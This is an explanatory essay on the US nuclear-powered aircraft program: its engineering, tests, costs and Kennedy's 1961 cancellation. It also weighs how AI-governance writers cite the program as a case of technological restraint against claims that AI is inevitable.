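# The abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft program as a precedent against technological inevitability

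## What was the nuclear-powered aircraft program, and how far did it get?

The Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion (ANP) program was a United States effort to build a military aircraft powered by heat from a nuclear reactor. It began in 1946 with feasibility studies called NEPA (Nuclear Energy for the Propulsion of Aircraft) and ended in March 1961, when President John F. Kennedy cancelled it. The Air Force paid for the engines and airframes. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, ran reactor development and paid for the reactors and their shielding. The Navy played a small role.

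A few writers on artificial intelligence now cite the program as a case of a government dropping a technology that its military badly wanted. They use it to argue against technological inevitability, the claim that if a technology is possible and the incentives are strong, someone will build it whatever people decide. They offer the aircraft as an example of technological restraint, a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that the decision-maker could have pursued. Giving up a machine that nobody could have built would not be restraint, so it matters how close the program came to a working aircraft.

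### The attraction of unlimited range

A bomber that burns chemical fuel can hardly fly both fast and far. *Comprehensive Technical Report General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Thornton and Rothstein, 1962), the company's summary of its ten years of work, quotes the NEPA study's list of what a reactor would change. A nuclear bomber could reach any point on the globe at high speed, by any route, and return by another. It could fly low, where radar has trouble detecting it, for essentially unlimited distances. It could circle the earth as fast as the earth turns and so fly its whole mission in the dark. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the program for Congress in 1963, records that by December 1953 the Air Force was telling the AEC that a bomber able to hit any target from bases inside the United States had the highest priority. Later plans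 emphasized endurance over range. The aircraft would carry ballistic missiles and stay in the air for five days at a time, so that a surprise attack could not catch it on the ground.

These hopes rested on the amount of energy in uranium. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, and each releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules when it fissions. Fissioning the whole kilogram therefore releases roughly 8 × 10¹³ joules, close to two million times the 4.3 × 10⁷ joules or so released by burning a kilogram of jet fuel.

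The reactor in the XNJ140, the last engine General Electric designed for the program, was designed to supply about 100 megawatts at cruise, according to What is Nuclear's *The Story of the Atomic Airplane*, a collection of recorded talks by program veterans. Over a day that comes to 8.6 × 10¹² joules, the energy in about 110 grams of uranium-235 or 200 tonnes of jet fuel. That much jet fuel would weigh more than a fully loaded B-36, the giant bomber the program used for its flight tests, which weighed about 186 tonnes at takeoff.

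### Where the advantage went

The aircraft would have gained far less than that factor of two million. The XNJ140 was supposed to run for 1,000 hours between refuelings, enough for about 500,000 miles, which Thornton and Rothstein put at roughly 100 times the range of a comparable chemical aircraft. That was still an enormous gain, but only in range. The aircraft would have flown below the speed of sound, and the designers had to accept extra weight to get the added range.

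The shield caused most of the trouble. A running reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays, and in the final design the crew sat only about 100 feet in front of the engines. Each layer of shielding stops a fixed fraction of the radiation that reaches it, so the intensity behind a thickness *x* falls roughly as e^(−μx), where μ depends on the material and the energy of the rays. A reactor a hundred times as powerful therefore needs only an extra thickness of ln(100)/μ, which is around nine centimeters of lead for a typical energetic gamma ray. But that much lead weighs about a tonne per square meter, and a lighter material doesn't help much because stopping gamma rays depends mostly on the shield's mass. A ship or submarine can carry that weight much more easily than an aircraft, which has to lift it.

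NEPA's engineers at first put all the shielding around the reactor, then found that they could save weight by dividing it between the reactor and the crew compartment. Radiation that leaves the side of a reactor can reach the crew only by scattering off the air or the fuselage, and it loses energy as it scatters. A thin wall beside the crew can therefore protect them as well as a thicker one beside the reactor. But a partly shielded reactor irradiated everything else nearby. The program spent years testing how well tires, oils, insulation and electronics withstood the radiation, and planned a hangar in Idaho where remote manipulators would lower the engines out of a parked aircraft that no mechanic could safely approach.

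Temperature was the other difficulty. In an ordinary jet engine, the flame heats the air from within, so the gas can be much hotter than the surrounding metal, which designers cool. In a reactor, the uranium sits inside solid fuel elements and the heat has to pass out through their surfaces, so the fuel elements are always hotter than the air. The veterans in What is Nuclear explain that this makes the problem entirely one of materials, because the engine can only be as hot as its fuel elements can bear. In General Electric's first test reactor, the fuel elements ran at about 1,700°F (930°C), while the air left the reactor at 1,280 to 1,380°F.

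The two difficulties made each other worse. A designer who could not run the fuel hotter had to give it more surface area, which required a larger core and therefore a larger shield all the way around it. The Air Force asked for a bomber that would cruise on nuclear heat and then dash at supersonic speed. Because of the limits of the available materials, the predicted weight rose and the predicted dash distance fell until the Pentagon dropped that version in December 1956.

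### Two ways to heat the air

General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which the reactor simply takes the place of the combustion chamber:

1. The engine's compressor draws in air and forces it into the reactor.
2. The air flows over the fuel elements, which heat it.
3. The hot air spins a turbine, which drives the compressor.
4. The air leaves through the nozzle at high speed and pushes the aircraft forward.

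Pratt & Whitney had the indirect cycle, which keeps the air out of the reactor:

1. Liquid metal flows through the reactor core and picks up heat.
2. In a heat exchanger it passes that heat to a second loop of liquid metal. The first loop becomes radioactive in the core, and the second keeps that radioactivity away from the engine.
3. Pumps send the second loop to radiators inside the jet engine.
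4. Air from the compressor passes over the radiators, heats up, and drives the turbine and the jet as before.

The direct cycle has fewer parts, and its coolant, air, cannot freeze, burn or run out, but its exhaust is radioactive. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight*, a chapter of the test site's history, describes how argon and other constituents of the air became radioactive on every run, and how fuel elements occasionally ruptured or melted and sent fission products up the stack. Safety officers allowed tests only in suitable weather, which annoyed the Air Force. The indirect cycle promised a smaller core, a lighter shield and a lighter power plant overall, because liquid metal carries heat far better than air, but it needed pumps, plumbing and heat exchangers reliable enough to fly.

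General Electric picked the direct cycle in August 1951 because it looked like the quickest way to get an aircraft flying, and left open which cycle was better in the long run. The company later argued that the direct cycle was also better in the long run, though it was not a neutral judge. A Pentagon advisory group concluded in early 1960 that the indirect cycle had more promise.

The indirect cycle lacked hardware. Its high point was a nine-day experiment in November 1954, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a small reactor at the temperatures a turbojet needs. Pratt & Whitney started with a design that used very hot water under pressure, dropped it in 1954 for a reactor whose molten fuel circulated through the core, and switched in 1957 to solid fuel cooled by liquid metal. The AEC noted that by late 1959 the company had still never built or operated a reactor. Its first was due in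 1963.

### What ran and what flew

General Electric therefore ran the serious tests, a series called the Heat Transfer Reactor Experiments (HTRE), at the AEC's reactor station in the Idaho desert. HTRE-1 coupled a reactor to a modified J47, a standard jet engine of the period. Operators started the engine on chemical fuel, then slowly withdrew the control rods. As the reactor heated the air, an automatic valve cut the fuel back until the engine ran on nuclear heat alone. Idaho National Laboratory dates this first nuclear-only run to 30 December 1955. Thornton and Rothstein give 31 January 1956, and GAO and the veterans agree with them on the month, so the later date is probably right.

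HTRE-1 worked. An insulation fault damaged three fuel cartridges in the first six hours, but after replacing them the team logged 150.8 hours at full nuclear power, against a goal of 100. However, the reactor gave off more gamma radiation than expected, so any future aircraft would need more shielding unless someone found a way to reduce it. The test also provided little evidence about how much an aircraft version would weigh, because the builders had not tried to make the apparatus small or light. It weighed about eighty tons and traveled on a rail dolly.

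HTRE-2 was the same reactor with a hexagonal hole, eleven inches across, cut through the middle for testing materials. From July 1957 until the program ended, engineers lowered samples of new fuel elements into the hole and ran them hot, for a total of 1,299 hours at high power. They cut off the air to some samples to see how the fuel would melt. Their main success was with fuel tubes made of beryllium oxide, a ceramic, which survived at around 2,500 to 2,800°F (1,370 to 1,540°C). Moisture in the air corroded the bare ceramic, but thin coatings of aluminum oxide or zirconia solved the problem.

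HTRE-3 looked more like an airplane power plant, with a reactor that lay on its side, had a flight-type shield and drove two J47s. According to Thornton and Rothstein's chronology, low-power testing began in 1958, and then a faulty electronic component gave a false power reading, the control rods came out too far, and the fuel overheated. After repairs the reactor reached full nuclear power in 1959 and had logged 126 hours by February 1960, including one unbroken run of 64.9 hours. In December 1960 it brought its engines up to speed without chemical fuel, although a starter motor still had to get them turning. This chronology contradicts two other accounts. Waid's *History in Two*, an article from an Air Force history office, has the reactor retiring in 1958, and Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) puts the 64-hour run in that year.

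None of these machines left the ground. One reactor did fly, in the rear bomb bay of the NB-36H, a converted B-36, but it did not power the plane, which used its usual piston and jet engines. According to Smithsonian magazine, the reactor weighed 35,000 pounds and produced one megawatt, about a hundredth of what the XNJ140 would need, and the crew sat in a nearly twelve-ton cockpit section lined with lead and rubber. The aircraft made 47 flights between September 1955 and March 1957, with the reactor running for 89 of its 215 hours in the air. A second plane followed to measure the radiation, and a third carried parachutists to seal off any crash site. The flights showed that a crew behind heavy shielding could work near a small reactor in the air.

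### A billion dollars and no prototype

In 1948 a panel of scientists convened by the AEC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that nuclear flight would take about fifteen years and cost well over a billion dollars. The program came close to both figures. GAO put the total cost to 30 June 1961 at about $1,040 million, with $839 million for operations and $201 million for facilities and equipment. The Air Force paid about $518 million, the AEC about $508 million and the Navy about $14 million. Of the operating money, $468 million went to the direct cycle, $209 million to the indirect cycle and only $102 million to airframes. About $17 million went to facilities that hardly anyone used, including the $8 million Idaho hangar. Its planned runway, more than four miles long, was never built.

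The program developed a good deal of reactor technology and employed more than 7,000 contractor workers, but it never flew an aircraft on nuclear power or had a prototype ready to test. The flight engine was also incomplete. General Electric had run its turbomachinery for 758 hours on chemical heat and finished designing its reactor, but was still waiting for permission to build the reactor. The reactors that had run in Idaho had powered old J47 jet engines instead.

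Estimates of how much work remained differ widely. In January 1961 David Shaw, who managed General Electric's program, told engineering audiences that the power plant would be ready whenever an airframe was. That was optimistic, since its reactor did not exist. Eighteen months earlier Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, had judged the program at least four years from flying a combination of airframe and power plant that could "just barely fly". The official schedule also gives little reason for confidence. In 1952 planners expected the first nuclear flight in 1957, in 1955 they expected it in 1960, and in 1958 they expected it in 1963. In 1960 they expected the military prototype to fly in 1965. These were different aircraft for different missions, so the dates don't show one project slipping, but each was about five years away when planners chose it. A forecast from April 1957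 put the first flight even further off, in late 1963 or 1964.

I would not rely wholly on either man. The 1960 advisory group is a more useful guide, and it found no fundamental limitation in either cycle that would rule out eventual success. With continued funding, an aircraft could probably have flown on nuclear heat in the mid-1960s. It is much less clear whether that aircraft would have done anything the Air Force needed, and none of the program's tests had settled that.

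## Why did the United States cancel it?

The Lexington Project, a 1948 panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, foresaw most of the reasons. Its members estimated the time and cost. According to Idaho National Laboratory, they also warned that guided missiles might make a nuclear bomber obsolete by the time it was ready, and that some of the aircraft would probably crash, leaving each crash site "uninhabitable".

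The panel also saw "a strong probability" that some version of nuclear flight would work, given enough money and skilled people. The Air Force quoted that sentence, while scientists and budget officials quoted the one about crash sites. The panel had told the government to decide whether the aircraft was worth its cost. The AEC put that question to the Pentagon in December 1948 and again two years later. According to GAO, the Pentagon did not answer until March 1951. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, then confirmed that they wanted an aircraft reactor but ranked it below the reactors that made material for bombs.

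### Who kept it going

The Air Force's main allies were the manufacturers and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the members of Congress who oversaw the AEC. Many physicists, the Bureau of the Budget and Charles Wilson, President Eisenhower's first defense secretary, opposed them. Wilson thought the result would have been "a bum airplane" even if everything had worked perfectly. For most of the 1950s, neither side prevailed for long.

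The program's supporters had money and jobs at stake. In 1956 General Electric estimated that it would cost about $2.5 billion to develop the power plant and deliver 120 of them, enough for the first thirty aircraft. The AEC was fast becoming Idaho's largest employer, and after rumors of cuts in 1953, local leaders decided they needed a protector in Washington. Senator Henry Dworshak then obtained a seat on the Joint Committee. The committee's members had also seen the Navy succeed with nuclear propulsion. In early 1955, according to Smithsonian magazine, they held a session aboard the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, 300 feet below the Atlantic, and told the Air Force and the AEC to "stop dawdling".

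This coalition could keep the money coming, but it could not get the government to settle on what the aircraft was for.

### Eight objectives in nine years

GAO's auditors divided the program's history after the feasibility studies into eight phases, each with its own objective.

| Period | Objective | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 1952 – May 1953 | Fly a modified B-36 on nuclear power in 1956–57 | The National Security Council judged the program unnecessary for national security |
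| May 1953 – Nov 1954 | Research on fuel and components, with no flight date | The Air Force declared an urgent need for a nuclear bomber |
| Nov 1954 – Dec 1956 | Weapon System 125-A, a bomber with a supersonic dash, ready in 1963 | Predicted performance fell too far short |
| Jan – Mar 1957 | Experimental development, with no plan to fly | The Joint Committee asked for a definite goal |
| Apr 1957 – Feb 1958 | Experimental development, leading to bombers in service by 1966–69 | Eisenhower rejected proposals for an early flight |
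| Mar – Oct 1958 | A subsonic aircraft with a real military use | The Air Force wrote a new requirement, CAMAL |
| Oct 1958 – Jul 1959 | CAMAL, a bomber that would stay aloft and launch missiles | The Pentagon put off any flight |
| Jul 1959 – Mar 1961 | Reactor experiments, then a choice between the two cycles | Kennedy cancelled the program |

The auditors did not judge whether each change was justified, but they doubted that any program of this size could succeed without steadier aims. The Air Force replied that the goal had changed because estimates of the technology and of military needs had changed. Both points are fair. The changes wasted time and money, but they also happened because the engineers could not meet the requirements for an aircraft the Pentagon could use, such as Weapon System 125-A, and the Pentagon could not see a use for the one they could probably build.

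The second problem became acute after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The Joint Committee's research subcommittee appealed directly to Eisenhower, and both services offered to make an early demonstration flight. The Navy wanted to put nuclear turboprops in a Princess, a large British flying boat. Eisenhower turned both services down in February 1958. He wanted a useful military aircraft, and he thought a demonstration flight would take effort away from the reactor and materials problems that had to be solved to build one.

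The Air Force tried to give the aircraft the military use it lacked with CAMAL, a continuously airborne missile launcher and low-level weapon system. In October 1958 the Air Force asked for $146.7 million for the coming fiscal year, part of it to start building two test aircraft. By 27 November the Pentagon had refused any flight testing and set the Air Force's share at $75 million.

### The Soviet bomber scare

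Four days later the trade magazine *Aviation Week* announced that the Soviet Union was already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. It printed sketches and dimensions, and claimed that observers had seen the aircraft near Moscow. *The Soviet Nuclear-powered Bomber* (1958), an editorial in the same issue, called the news "a sickening shock" to Americans who had persevered despite "financial starvation, scientific scoffing and top-level indifference".

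Eisenhower faced many questions about the reported Soviet flight at his press conference on 10 December. *Fakes that pay off*, an account by the Canadian museum group Ingenium, quotes his reply that there was "no reliable evidence of any kind" that the Soviets had flown a nuclear-powered aircraft. According to Time's *Slow Bird*, Pentagon officials also doubted the report and were prepared to endure the propaganda if the Soviets did fly first.

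Eisenhower was right. Garthoff (2016), who compared the article with the secret intelligence estimates of the period, concludes that someone made up most of it to win support for the American program. The details did resemble a real Soviet bomber prototype, which Western intelligence called Bounder. *“Av Week” and the Soviet Atomic Bomber*, a forum discussion, identifies it as the Myasishchev M-50, which had ordinary jet engines. According to Smithsonian magazine, historians suspect a deliberate leak because the article matched classified reports, including a briefing on the Bounder. It is less clear whether the leaker knew the material was wrong. Air Force intelligence officers may well have believed something like it, since they dissented from eight of the eleven national estimates that discussed the subject between 1958 and 1961, each time putting the Soviets further ahead.

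Aviation Week's own retrospective, *1958*, now calls the magazine's report "an elaborate hoax" and credits it with helping to extend the program's funding for a few more years. The retrospective probably overstates the report's effect on funding. The program lost its flight objective seven months after the report appeared, and Eisenhower approved cuts in 1959 and again in 1960. The scare may have made outright cancellation harder, but the Air Force still did not get the test aircraft it had asked for.

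The Soviets did have a program, partly spurred by the American one. Garthoff recounts that Soviet intelligence learned of a flight by the reactor-carrying NB-36H in December 1955, and that Soviet officials took it as a step toward a nuclear bomber and gave their own work more priority. Their engineers put a reactor in a Tu-95, their largest bomber, and nicknamed the plane the Swallow. It first flew with the reactor aboard in the summer of 1961, after Kennedy had cancelled the American program, and like the NB-36H it flew on its ordinary engines. The engineers soon found the shielding problem too great, long-range missiles and conventional aircraft were weakening the case for continuing, and the Soviet Union never built a nuclear bomber either.

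Kennedy cancelled the aircraft without knowing how the Soviet effort would end, and without any agreement that the Soviets would cancel theirs. In 1960, American intelligence still considered a Soviet test flight possible within a few years, although it did not expect nuclear-powered bombers to be in service before 1966.

### Kennedy's decision

By the summer of 1959 the military had stopped claiming a definite need for a nuclear aircraft. In June the Joint Chiefs reported that they saw considerable potential in one and wanted flight tests as soon as these were technically feasible. But they could not state a military requirement or say what weapon system the aircraft would serve. York, the Pentagon's research director, thought no reasonable program could produce a dependable military aircraft before about 1970, and that nobody could foresee what the services would need by then. He accepted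 that this uncertainty also made it impossible to prove the aircraft useless, but he saw no reason to hurry a weak one into the air and directed the money toward better reactors.

Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, cut the program in half. It funded only one of the two engine designs and did not specify which. Supporters made a final offer, saying an aircraft could fly in 1963 for "less than one-fifth of one billion dollars". According to Idaho National Laboratory's historian, the Joint Committee knew this aircraft would be a slow showpiece whose only purpose was to be first.

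Kennedy ended work on both engines and the airframe in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* of 28 March 1961. He wrote that after nearly fifteen years and about $1 billion, the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". He added that stopping would save $35 million in the next year's defense budget, on top of the January cut, and avoid spending at least another $1 billion to reach a first experimental flight.

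Kennedy cancelled the aircraft but kept the research on high-temperature materials and high-performance reactors, moving it to the AEC's budget "where it belongs, as a non-defense research item". GAO puts the AEC's budget for this work in fiscal 1962 at about $20 million. Two thirds of it went to a reactor experiment at Pratt & Whitney, and the rest paid for materials research there, at General Electric and at Oak Ridge. The government therefore went on developing much of the technology that a later attempt would need.

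The program's old coalition protested the cancellation but failed to reverse it. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from manufacturers. Idaho's governor warned Kennedy that losing 500 jobs would be a disaster for the state. Melvin Price, the program's chief advocate on the Joint Committee, was furious, but Ingenium's account suggests that he could hardly attack a popular new president of his own party.

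### Weighing the causes

Missiles are the best single explanation for the cancellation. The first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the Atlas, entered service in September 1959, and the submarine-launched Polaris followed in November 1960. An ICBM could reach the Soviet Union from the United States without a crew or refueling, and a submerged submarine was very hard to destroy in a surprise attack. Those were the two advantages the Air Force had wanted from a nuclear bomber. Kennedy did not mention missiles in his paragraph on the aircraft, but he listed the cancellation among the savings that progress elsewhere had made possible. In the same message he asked for ten more Polaris submarines and to double production capacity for the Minuteman, a newer ICBM.

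Ordinary bombers were taking over the rest of the job. Kennedy asked for money so that the Air Force could keep one eighth of its heavy bombers in the air at any time, and for another $50 million for Skybolt, a ballistic missile with a 1,000-mile range that a B-52 could launch in flight. This was close to the CAMAL mission. Refueling from tankers in the air made it possible without a reactor, though it required more aircraft and more fuel.

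But missiles cannot be the whole explanation, because they weakened the case for the B-70, a planned bomber that would fly at three times the speed of sound, just as much. Kennedy wrote that missiles made the B-70 "unnecessary and economically unjustifiable" as a full weapon system, yet he kept a small number of prototypes in case the missiles performed worse than expected. Some histories, including Idaho National Laboratory's, list the B-70 among the weapons he cancelled that day, but his text shows that he only cut it back. The reduced B-70 project needed about $500 million more. The nuclear aircraft needed at least twice that for one experimental flight, so it was a much worse way to keep an alternative to missiles available.

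The main problem was that the aircraft would not have been good enough. A Pentagon study group found that it offered no substantial improvement over chemically fueled aircraft, and by the time better reactors were ready, the missiles would have been in place for years. Writers often overstate the technical failure. Ruhl's *Why There Are No Nuclear Airplanes* suggests that shielding a crew might be impossible, and Stephen Schwartz, a nuclear weapons expert, told Smithsonian magazine that the shield made the aircraft too heavy to fly anywhere. The people who reviewed the hardware at the time disagreed. The AEC's General Advisory Committee concluded in May 1959 that General Electric's reactor could fly an experimental aircraft, and the Pentagon's 1960 advisory group found no fundamental barrier in either cycle.

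In General Electric's account, by contrast, Thornton and Rothstein wrote that the termination was "based primarily" on the lack of a specific military requirement for the aircraft then under development. This is compatible with Kennedy's explanation, although Stoffel (2000), in *Dreams of Nuclear Flight*, treats the two as a disagreement. Kennedy wrote about a "militarily useful" aircraft, and it is hard to call an aircraft useful if no service has a requirement for it. The company was right about the missing requirement, which the Joint Chiefs had admitted in 1959. But its account understates the engineers' responsibility, because the Air Force had issued a very specific requirement in 1955 and the program could not meet it.

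The remaining cost mattered more than the billion dollars already spent, and Kennedy's estimate of it is far more believable than the supporters'. In 1959 the Joint Committee put the program's spending at $150 million a year. At that rate the supporters' $200 million would have lasted about sixteen months. General Electric's schedule had the engine ready for flight in mid-1965, so continuing until then would have cost more than $600 million, not counting the airframes and a base to fly them from. The United States could still have afforded another billion, and the cost was decisive only because Kennedy expected so little in return. He was adding to the defense budget that spring, and he wrote that he would not shrink from necessary costs.

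Safety concerns played a smaller and less direct part in the cancellation. In 1957 safety officers in Idaho tested how reactor fuel might behave in a crash, in an exercise nicknamed Operation Wiener Roast. A fuel element survived two hours in burning jet fuel almost intact. They then heated one in an induction furnace, where it melted within ninety seconds and released a faintly radioactive cloud that drifted over a neighboring site. That December a committee on hazards advised against peacetime test flights over the continental United States with any reactor that could release significant radioactivity in a crash. A year later the AEC decided that no test flights could start from Idaho or any of its other sites, and told the Air Force to fly from a coast or an island and only over the ocean. But it did not formally notify the Pentagon of the decision until September 1959, two months after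 builders had finished the Idaho hangar.

The AEC's refusal made the program more awkward and expensive but did not stop it. The Air Force planned to test the aircraft on the ground in Idaho and then haul it overland to the coast. The program continued for more than two years after the refusal, and Kennedy did not mention safety in his paragraph on the aircraft. Radiation hurt the program most by requiring a heavy shield, whose weight kept the aircraft from performing well enough to compete with missiles and ordinary bombers.

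## How is the program used to argue that AI is not inevitable?

People who argue that AI is not inevitable use the nuclear-powered aircraft as a counterexample to the simplest form of technological inevitability, the universal claim that if people can build a strategically valuable technology, somebody will. The Air Force badly wanted the aircraft and engineers could probably have built one, but nobody did.

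### The claim in public debate

People rarely state outright the universal claim that any feasible technology will be developed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quotes a version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was describing the view and apparently does not share it. In his example, a policymaker proposes cutting funds for a risky field, and scientists answer that this is futile. They argue that if the technology is feasible, someone will develop it regardless of her scruples, and that this is more certain the more powerful the technology is expected to be.

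In politics, the inevitability claim is usually made about AI specifically. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that industry witnesses described AI's development as unavoidable and that senators adopted the idea. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", arguing that the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

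Dally argued that nobody can recall a technology that already exists. The aircraft program is poor evidence about that because it ended before any nuclear-powered aircraft flew. Blumenthal argued that people will not stop while the potential reward is so large. The universal claim rests on this reasoning, and the program is relevant to it.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the argument that competition makes AI inevitable back to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. In 1983 Vinge declared that a technological "singularity", a transformation of human life by superhuman machine intelligence, was bound to come. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he added a reason based on human nature: people had so much to gain that they would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini think disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely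 about how technology develops over time, and much less about the machines themselves. If they are right, the history of a 1950s project to build a nuclear-powered bomber is relevant evidence.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same sense of destiny in an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which humanity learns over thousands of years to "melt sand" into computer chips and so arrives at AI. This account makes AI look like the end of a natural process and leaves out the funding decisions and technical disputes along the way. An opinion article in The Guardian takes the opposite view: "No technology is inevitable, not even something as tempting as AGI." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) The article points to times when people held back valuable technologies.

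### Maas's list of paths untaken

The main work to count nuclear-powered aircraft among those technologies is Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance. His argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI might prove so dangerous that the world would do better to delay it or go without it.
2. Many people think such restraint is hopeless. AI promises large military and economic advantages, so anyone who holds back just leaves the field to someone less careful.
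3. But governments and others have often delayed or abandoned strategically promising technologies, including some that people at the time thought inevitable.
4. The known cases probably understate how often this happens, because people forget technologies that nobody built, or misread why they went unbuilt.
5. Some of these decisions came from worries about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Laws and policies can influence such things.
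6. Forecasts about AI should take this record into account, and should be less pessimistic about restraint as a result.

Maas makes this argument cautiously. He writes that the record offers no reliable blueprint, that AI lacks several features that made past restraint easier, and that restraint may turn out to be undesirable. He wants restraint to be available as a backup. When he reposted the essay for readers interested in AI risk, he added that he did not yet think restraint was warranted.

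The aircraft plays a very small part in this argument. The introduction mentions "atomic planes", and a later list of abandoned projects includes the clause "nuclear-powered aircraft fell prey to risk concerns and costs". The essay drew on a longer list, which Maas said in an online comment had about 160 candidate cases. He had subjectively rated them for how strong the restraint was and how well they transfer to AI. He called the list preliminary and said many of the cases needed much more investigation.

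### How rare the example is

Explicit uses of the aircraft in debates about AI are few and brief. Apart from Maas's, the clearest is a reader's comment on an online essay that argued for slowing the AI race. The reader asked whether similar arguments applied to the aircraft, which Carl Vinson, the long-time chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had championed because he believed the Soviet Union was ahead. Maas offers the case as an example of restraint, but here it becomes a warning about racing a rival who may not be ahead. The history supports the warning fairly well, since the Soviet nuclear bomber reported in 1958 did not exist.

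Other writers make similar arguments to Maas's without mentioning the aircraft. Grace, who credits Maas's spreadsheet as part of her inspiration, lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, among them nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, names human cloning, human germ-line engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a running collection by the research group AI Impacts, has seventeen entries, including airships but not nuclear aircraft. *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book calling for a halt to superhuman AI, uses regulated industries from nuclear power to hairdressing as its examples.

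Scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology also tend to study episodes other than the aircraft program. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She groups them under early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules, with no theme for cancelled nuclear projects. The works cover episodes such as the race to build the first bomb and the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control.

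### Why people drop technologies

Many of the technologies on these lists met resistance because of the harm they might do. Maas cites the treaties that ended the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era. AI Impacts has investigated geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In each case, opposition from scientists, regulators or the public held back something worth billions of dollars, or trillions by some estimates.

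Other technologies were abandoned because they cost too much or worked poorly. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a railgun, which uses electricity instead of explosives to fire a projectile more than 200 nautical miles. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly because each shot took so much power, and ships could not generate enough electricity. Meanwhile, hypersonic missiles and lasers were maturing, and the Navy cancelled the gun in 2021. The railgun is the closest match to the nuclear-powered aircraft because both projects produced impressive tests but no usable weapon, and in both cases missiles offered an easier way to do much of the job.

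Institutional conflict can also stop or delay a technology. Maas blames infighting for delays in India's nuclear weapons program and in the early Soviet ICBM force, and attributes the end of the French hovertrain, a train designed to ride on a cushion of air, to conflicts of interest among state elites. The aircraft program also had a lot of infighting, but much of it kept the work going.

Some of these attributions are doubtful. Maas says that concerns about risk and treaty commitments led the United States to give up nuclear ramjet cruise missiles. But according to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), Project Pluto (the American ramjet missile) and a nuclear version of the Snark cruise missile ended because Congress felt that nuclear propulsion "lacked a well-defined military purpose". That is very close to what happened to the aircraft. Maas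 also cites risk and treaty commitments as the reasons for dropping Excalibur, a proposed missile defense that would have used a nuclear explosion to power its laser beams. AI Impacts, however, lists Excalibur separately from the technologies that people resisted because of their dangers. Mistakes like these matter to the fifth step of Maas's argument, which depends on why people abandoned the technologies.

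Cancellations also don't always last. In 2018 Russia announced the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Chinese researchers now publish most of the literature on uncrewed nuclear aircraft. Maas's list includes an AI program, a ten-year, $1 billion effort to build intelligent machines that the Pentagon's research agency began in 1983. Horowitz and Kahn, in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, recount that the Pentagon considered it a failure and that funders then avoided the field for years, before AI again became "the darling of the national security services". Someone writing in the mid-1990s could have cited machine intelligence as an abandoned technology.

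### What one cancelled program can prove

A single exception refutes the universal claim that people will build every valuable technology they can. The nuclear-powered aircraft is an exception if it was feasible and valuable but never built. The Pentagon's advisers found no fundamental barrier to building it, and no crewed aircraft has ever flown on nuclear power. Its value is harder to settle because the answer depends on who was judging and when. It was the Air Force's highest priority in 1953, but by 1959 there was no military requirement for it.

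The aircraft is a counterexample to the claim that valuable technologies are inevitable, if "valuable" means that the military starting the project considers the technology valuable. A defender can reply that the aircraft was not really valuable, as everyone could see once the engineering had gone badly and missiles had arrived. But then the claim loses most of its use, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies it covers. Someone who calls AI inevitable because it would be so valuable is relying on an advance estimate of its value, and the Air Force's advance estimate for the aircraft was badly wrong.

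A defender can also point out that the claim sets no deadline. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which Grace quotes alongside his example of the policymaker, is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology allows, provided research does not effectively cease. Sixty-five years without a nuclear bomber do not contradict this, but they show that "eventually" can be a long time, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to delay a technology rather than ban it forever.

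The program's cancellation is also not evidence against the narrower claim that people will build a technology if it brings quick, very large advantages and has no good substitute.

A counterexample also doesn't show how often people abandon valuable, feasible technologies. The rate is *a*/*n*, where *n* is the number of such technologies that people seriously considered and *a* is the number they gave up. Even if all of Maas's 160 or so candidates were genuine, they would supply only *a*. The rate would be 80 percent if people had considered 200 such technologies, but 1 percent if they had considered 16,000. Nobody knows *n*, and Maas looked specifically for abandoned technologies, so his list can't be used to estimate it.

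His point about forgotten cases has some force here. Adding *k* forgotten abandonments raises both numbers, and (*a* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*) is larger than *a*/*n* as long as people built at least one of the technologies. Correcting for forgotten cases would therefore raise the estimate, but both the original estimate and the size of the increase are unknown. Removing the candidates that turn out not to be restraint would lower it.

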